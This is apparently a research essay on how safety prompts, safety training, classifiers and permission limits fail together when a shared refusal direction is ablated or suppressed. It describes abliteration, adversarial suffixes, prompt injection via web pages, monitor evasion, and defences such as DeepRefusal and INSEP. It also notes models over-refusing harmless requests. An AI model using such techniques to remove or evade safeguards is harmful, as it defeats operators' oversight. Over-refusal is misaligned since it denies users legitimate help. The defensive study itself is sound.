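Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests. Training alone would miss 100 of them, and the safety prompt alone would miss 300, or 30%. If the misses are independent, the prompt also misses 30% of the 100 that training misses, so both layers fail on 30 requests, or 3%.

Now suppose that both layers need the same pathway, and that something, perhaps an adversarial suffix, disables it on 50 of the 1,000 requests (5%). Both layers miss those 50, which are already included in the 100 that training misses and the 300 that the prompt misses. On the other 950 requests, training misses 50 and the prompt misses 250. If these misses are independent, about 13 requests get past both layers (50 × 250/950). Both layers therefore fail on about 63 requests in total, or 6.3%, more than twice as many as before.

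An operator who tested each layer separately could not tell the two cases apart, because the miss rates would be 10% and 30% in both. The shared fault also limits how much a better prompt can help. If a rewrite reduced the prompt's misses from 300 to 100, joint failures would fall to 10 with independent layers, but only to about 53 with the shared fault.

The benefit of independent failures grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always coincide, which makes nine of the safeguards redundant. Dung and Mai infer that research should often favour safeguards that fail for unusual reasons, even over more reliable ones that fail alongside the rest. Their analysis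 is theoretical and covers AI alignment methods in general, not safety prompts.

A high rate of joint failure would not prove that the safety prompt and safety training share a pathway, because some requests are harder for both to catch. Suppose half of the requests are plain and half are disguised. Training misses 2% of the plain requests and 18% of the disguised ones, while the prompt misses 10% and 50%. Overall, training misses 10% of requests and the prompt misses 30%, so both would miss 3% if their failures were independent across all requests. But if their failures are independent only within each half, both miss 0.2% of the plain requests and 9% of the disguised ones, or 4.6% overall. To find out whether a shared pathway is responsible, researchers have to disable it, as ablation does.

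### Edited weights, hostile inputs and edited prompts

In the example, the pathway failed on 5% of requests, but an edit to the model's weights can disable it on every request until someone replaces the model. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Someone who ablates the refusal direction usually also runs the model, so they can delete the safety prompt. Arditi and colleagues reported results without a system prompt for this reason. Against this attacker, it doesn't matter whether the prompt would still work after the ablation.

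It does matter when one party edits the model and another writes its rules. A hobbyist might publish an abliterated model because the original refused too many harmless questions. The shop might then install it and rely on a system prompt to limit what the assistant does. The damage can also be accidental, as when Lyu and colleagues weakened Llama-2's refusals by training it on school maths. In these cases the shop wants its prompt to work, but it can't assume that it will, because Llama-2 and Qwen behaved differently after ablation.

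Users of a hosted assistant normally can't change its weights or system prompt, but they choose what to type. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions that the model refused alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, activations for the instructions alone aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and the alignment stayed high with the random suffix. The adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions.

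They then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that alignment with the refusal direction fell markedly under jailbreak prompts.

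If prompted refusals depend on the same direction, such an input should weaken them too. The attention result suggests that prompted refusals might fail even if they use a different direction. A model has to process the request to determine whether a prompt rule covers it. If it does so through the same eight heads, a suffix that shifts their attention away from the request could stop both prompted and trained refusals before the refusal step. Arditi and colleagues did not test this.

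Zheng and colleagues combined suffixes with safety prompts, but their suffixes were too weak to settle the question. The suffixes raised average compliance by less than five percentage points, with or without Llama-2's official prompt.

Other faults affect only the prompt. A software update might drop a line from it, a long conversation might push it out of the model's context, or a web page that the assistant reads might contain instructions to ignore earlier rules. The prompt rule then stops working, but the trained refusals remain because the weights haven't changed. A safety prompt and safety training can therefore back each other up even if they share the last step before a refusal, since either one can trigger that step.

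This backup covers only what the model was trained to refuse. If the shop's rule against discussing competitors' prices disappears, no trained refusal replaces it.

The table shows what each fault would do if it worked completely.

| Fault | If both layers need one refusal direction | If prompt rules have a separate pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the direction from the weights but keeps the prompt | Both fail | Trained refusals fail; prompt rules hold |
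| Someone removes the direction and deletes the prompt | Both fail | Both fail |
| An input suppresses the direction | Both fail | Trained refusals fail; prompt rules may hold |
| Someone deletes or overrides the prompt rule | Prompt rules fail; trained refusals hold | Prompt rules fail; trained refusals hold |

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Developers can try to make refusal less dependent on one direction. DeepRefusal, a method by Xie and colleagues, fine-tunes a model to keep refusing harmful requests while part of its refusal signal is missing. They estimate the refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' procedure. During training, the method selects each layer with a probability of 50%, selects each token within those layers with the same probability, and ablates the direction there. In some training examples, the answer begins with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful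 text, and the model has to break off and refuse.

The researchers then attacked the trained models by ablating either the direction from the original model or a new one estimated from the defended model. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Original model, ablated | DeepRefusal, original direction ablated | DeepRefusal, new direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
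| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

In Llama-2, ablating the old refusal direction no longer had any effect, but ablating the new one still produced harmful answers to more than a third of requests. Training seems to have rebuilt refusal partly along another direction that an attacker can find. Llama-3 was more resistant. Xie and colleagues attacked it with directions constructed in five ways, and none raised attack success above 1.3%.

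However, the method is sensitive to the ablation probability. Lowering it from 50% to 30% raised attack success on the defended Llama-3 to 73.5%. A higher probability made the model refuse more harmless requests. On harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, it refused 28.5% at a probability of 50% and 49.5% when training ablated the direction everywhere. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3's score on MT-bench, a test of conversational quality, from 6.89 to 5.94.

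Another approach builds safety into pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compares versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on different data. One version learned from a raw mixture of text. Others learned from text filtered for safety, either alone or with additions: unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags that mark harmful content, and example refusals. The researchers gave each model and its abliterated copy 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The raw and filter-only versions lost refusals after abliteration. Among the safety-trained versions, the one with every addition lost the fewest refusals.

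The researchers conclude that combining these ingredients spreads safety signals across the model, so that removing one direction erases less. But the ablation may also have removed the wrong direction. The researchers describe centring the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately before looking for the direction of greatest variation. That would subtract the difference between the two averages, which is what a difference in means is supposed to capture. The edit still reduced refusals in several models, but not in a Qwen3 model, although in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* ablation got Qwen3-8B to answer many harmful requests.

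### Hiding the direction from an attacker

To ablate the refusal direction, an attacker must first find it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to make it harder to find by editing a model's weights before release. Some weights write the refusal signal to the residual stream, and weights in later layers read it. The edit makes the writing weights produce small random vectors, called aliases, in place of the signal. It then adjusts the reading weights so that the model behaves nearly as before.

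In Truong's refusal score, higher numbers mean stronger refusal. Ablation lowered Llama-3 8B's score from 10.03 to 5.69 without the defence and from 10.24 to 7.85 with it. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 7.12 to −16.01 without the defence and from 7.20 to −1.31 with it, so ablation still weakened refusal considerably in the defended model. The defence cut Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. It gives no protection if an attacker can get the original weights, and Truong tested it against only one attack.

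Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train a model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means. They measure the separation between the two groups of projections as

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average projections for harmful and harmless requests, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If training brings the averages to within 0.2 of each other, d falls to 0.02, and an attacker who subtracts one average from the other finds very little difference to exploit.

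A model could reach a low d by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, training also penalises the model for departing from the original model's refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Each step works on the prompts that are currently easiest to separate.

Brugere and colleagues tested the defence on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit weights and a fifth that writes the opening words of a compliant answer for the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harm was 0.499 without a defence and 0.083 with INSEP. When they retested Truong's aliases, average harm was 0.162. That figure makes the aliases look more effective than they were, because some of the protected models were no longer very useful. Only 17% of the answers from a protected Gemma 2 2B addressed the question directly.

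INSEP has limits too. The main version flattens the difference only at the last token of the prompt. When an attacker could choose among the last five tokens, worst-case harm in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.328 with this version and 0.795 without a defence. Training the defence on all five tokens lowered the first figure to 0.133. Neither version is meant to stop an attacker who retrains the model. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, harm in the same model was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

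None of these four studies varied a safety prompt in its main experiments, so we don't know whether the defended models still obey prompt rules after ablation, or even whether they obey them as well as undefended models do when there is no attack. INSEP's training prompts come from collections of harmful requests and everyday tasks, so the training does nothing specific to preserve the effect of the shop's rule. If that rule worked through the difference between averages that INSEP flattens, the defence could weaken it.

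How much a defence is likely to help prompt rules also depends on how it works. Hiding a shared direction would protect both prompt rules and trained refusals. DeepRefusal may instead build a backup mechanism that responds only to the harmful requests used in its training, which would restore trained refusals but not the shop's rule.

### Checks outside the model

A separate classifier can read each request or answer and block the harmful ones. Removing the refusal direction from the assistant doesn't affect the classifier, because it is a different program. Xie and colleagues note that operators can combine such filters with safety training, though this adds components and running costs.

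A permission limit depends even less on the assistant's activations. The shop could stop its search tool from opening competitors' websites. If the assistant then tried to look up a competitor's price, the software would reject the call whether or not the model tended to refuse such requests. Permission limits are especially useful for agents because many models refuse less often when they act through tools.

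In the numerical example, about 63 of 1,000 harmful requests got past both training and the prompt. Adding a classifier that misses 20% of requests, independently of the other two layers, would reduce the 63 to about 13. But if its misses included the 50 requests on which the pathway fails, about 52 would get through.

That could happen if the classifier came from the same model as the assistant, or was trained on the same data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI to write, defend and test software, warns that models with a common origin miss the same problems. It cites evidence from many pairs of models that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A stronger classifier could therefore catch more requests overall and still miss many of the same ones as the assistant.

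Using the assistant to check itself is riskier still. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all responses to harmful requests as refusals. GPT-5, the judge that agreed best with human raters, counted some of those responses as answers. An operator who relied on labels like SmolLM2's and GLM-4's would think the assistant was still refusing harmful requests after it had stopped.

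A check that is independent of the model can still depend on the people who run the model. Brugere and colleagues point out that companies hosting a model can add input filters, monitoring and limits on use, and can withdraw access. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out all of these safeguards, along with the safety prompt. An honest mistake can also affect both the prompt and the check. If the shop copies the competitors named in its system prompt into the search tool's block list, any competitor missing from the prompt will also be missing from the block list.

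### One place to monitor and strengthen

A shared pathway is a weakness, but it also gives defenders a single place to work on. In the numerical example, halving the pathway's failures would reduce joint failures from 6.3% to just under 4%, while halving the prompt's other misses would reduce them only to about 5.7%.

DeepRefusal shows that concentrating on one direction can be effective. After ablation, attack success on Llama-3 was 0.2% when Xie and colleagues trained with a single direction for the whole model, and 77.4% when they used a separate direction for each layer. But strengthening the pathway can increase refusals of every kind, including unwarranted ones like Gemma's refusal to list the benefits of yoga.

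A shared pathway would also make an edited model easier to check. Before installing a model from someone else, the shop could send it a few plainly harmful requests without a system prompt. If the model answered them, the shop would have reason to doubt that it would follow the rules in the shop's own prompt. If prompt rules worked separately, the shop would learn nothing about them from this test and would have to test each rule.

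Monitoring the pathway during use is harder because an attack that suppresses the refusal can also defeat the monitor. In Qwen 1.8B, the adversarial suffix lowered harmful requests' projection on the refusal direction to about the level of harmless ones, so an alarm triggered by a high projection would miss them. A better monitor would measure harmfulness in another part of the activations. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that this is possible, since models can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

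In INSEP, a clearer case, Brugere and colleagues compared two directions in Llama-3.2-1B: the usual difference in means, and a direction chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as possible. For each direction, they measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%, and measured harm after ablating the direction.

| Model | Direction | Harmful prompt scores higher | Harm after ablation |
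|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difference in means | 99.7% | 0.540 |
| Original | Best separator | 100.0% | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 48.8% | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Best separator | 99.9% | 0.036 |

In the defended model, the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts still did so almost perfectly, but ablating it hardly made the model more harmful. Defenders could therefore use this direction to detect harmful prompts without giving attackers a way to switch refusal off by ablating it.

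The alarm may be easier to evade than these percentages suggest. The same direction already separated the prompts in the original model's first layer, before the model had processed them much, so it probably tracks what a prompt is about. A disguised harmful request might not trigger the alarm. A question about whether a kettle costs less elsewhere wouldn't trigger it either, so the shop would need a separate check for competitors' prices.
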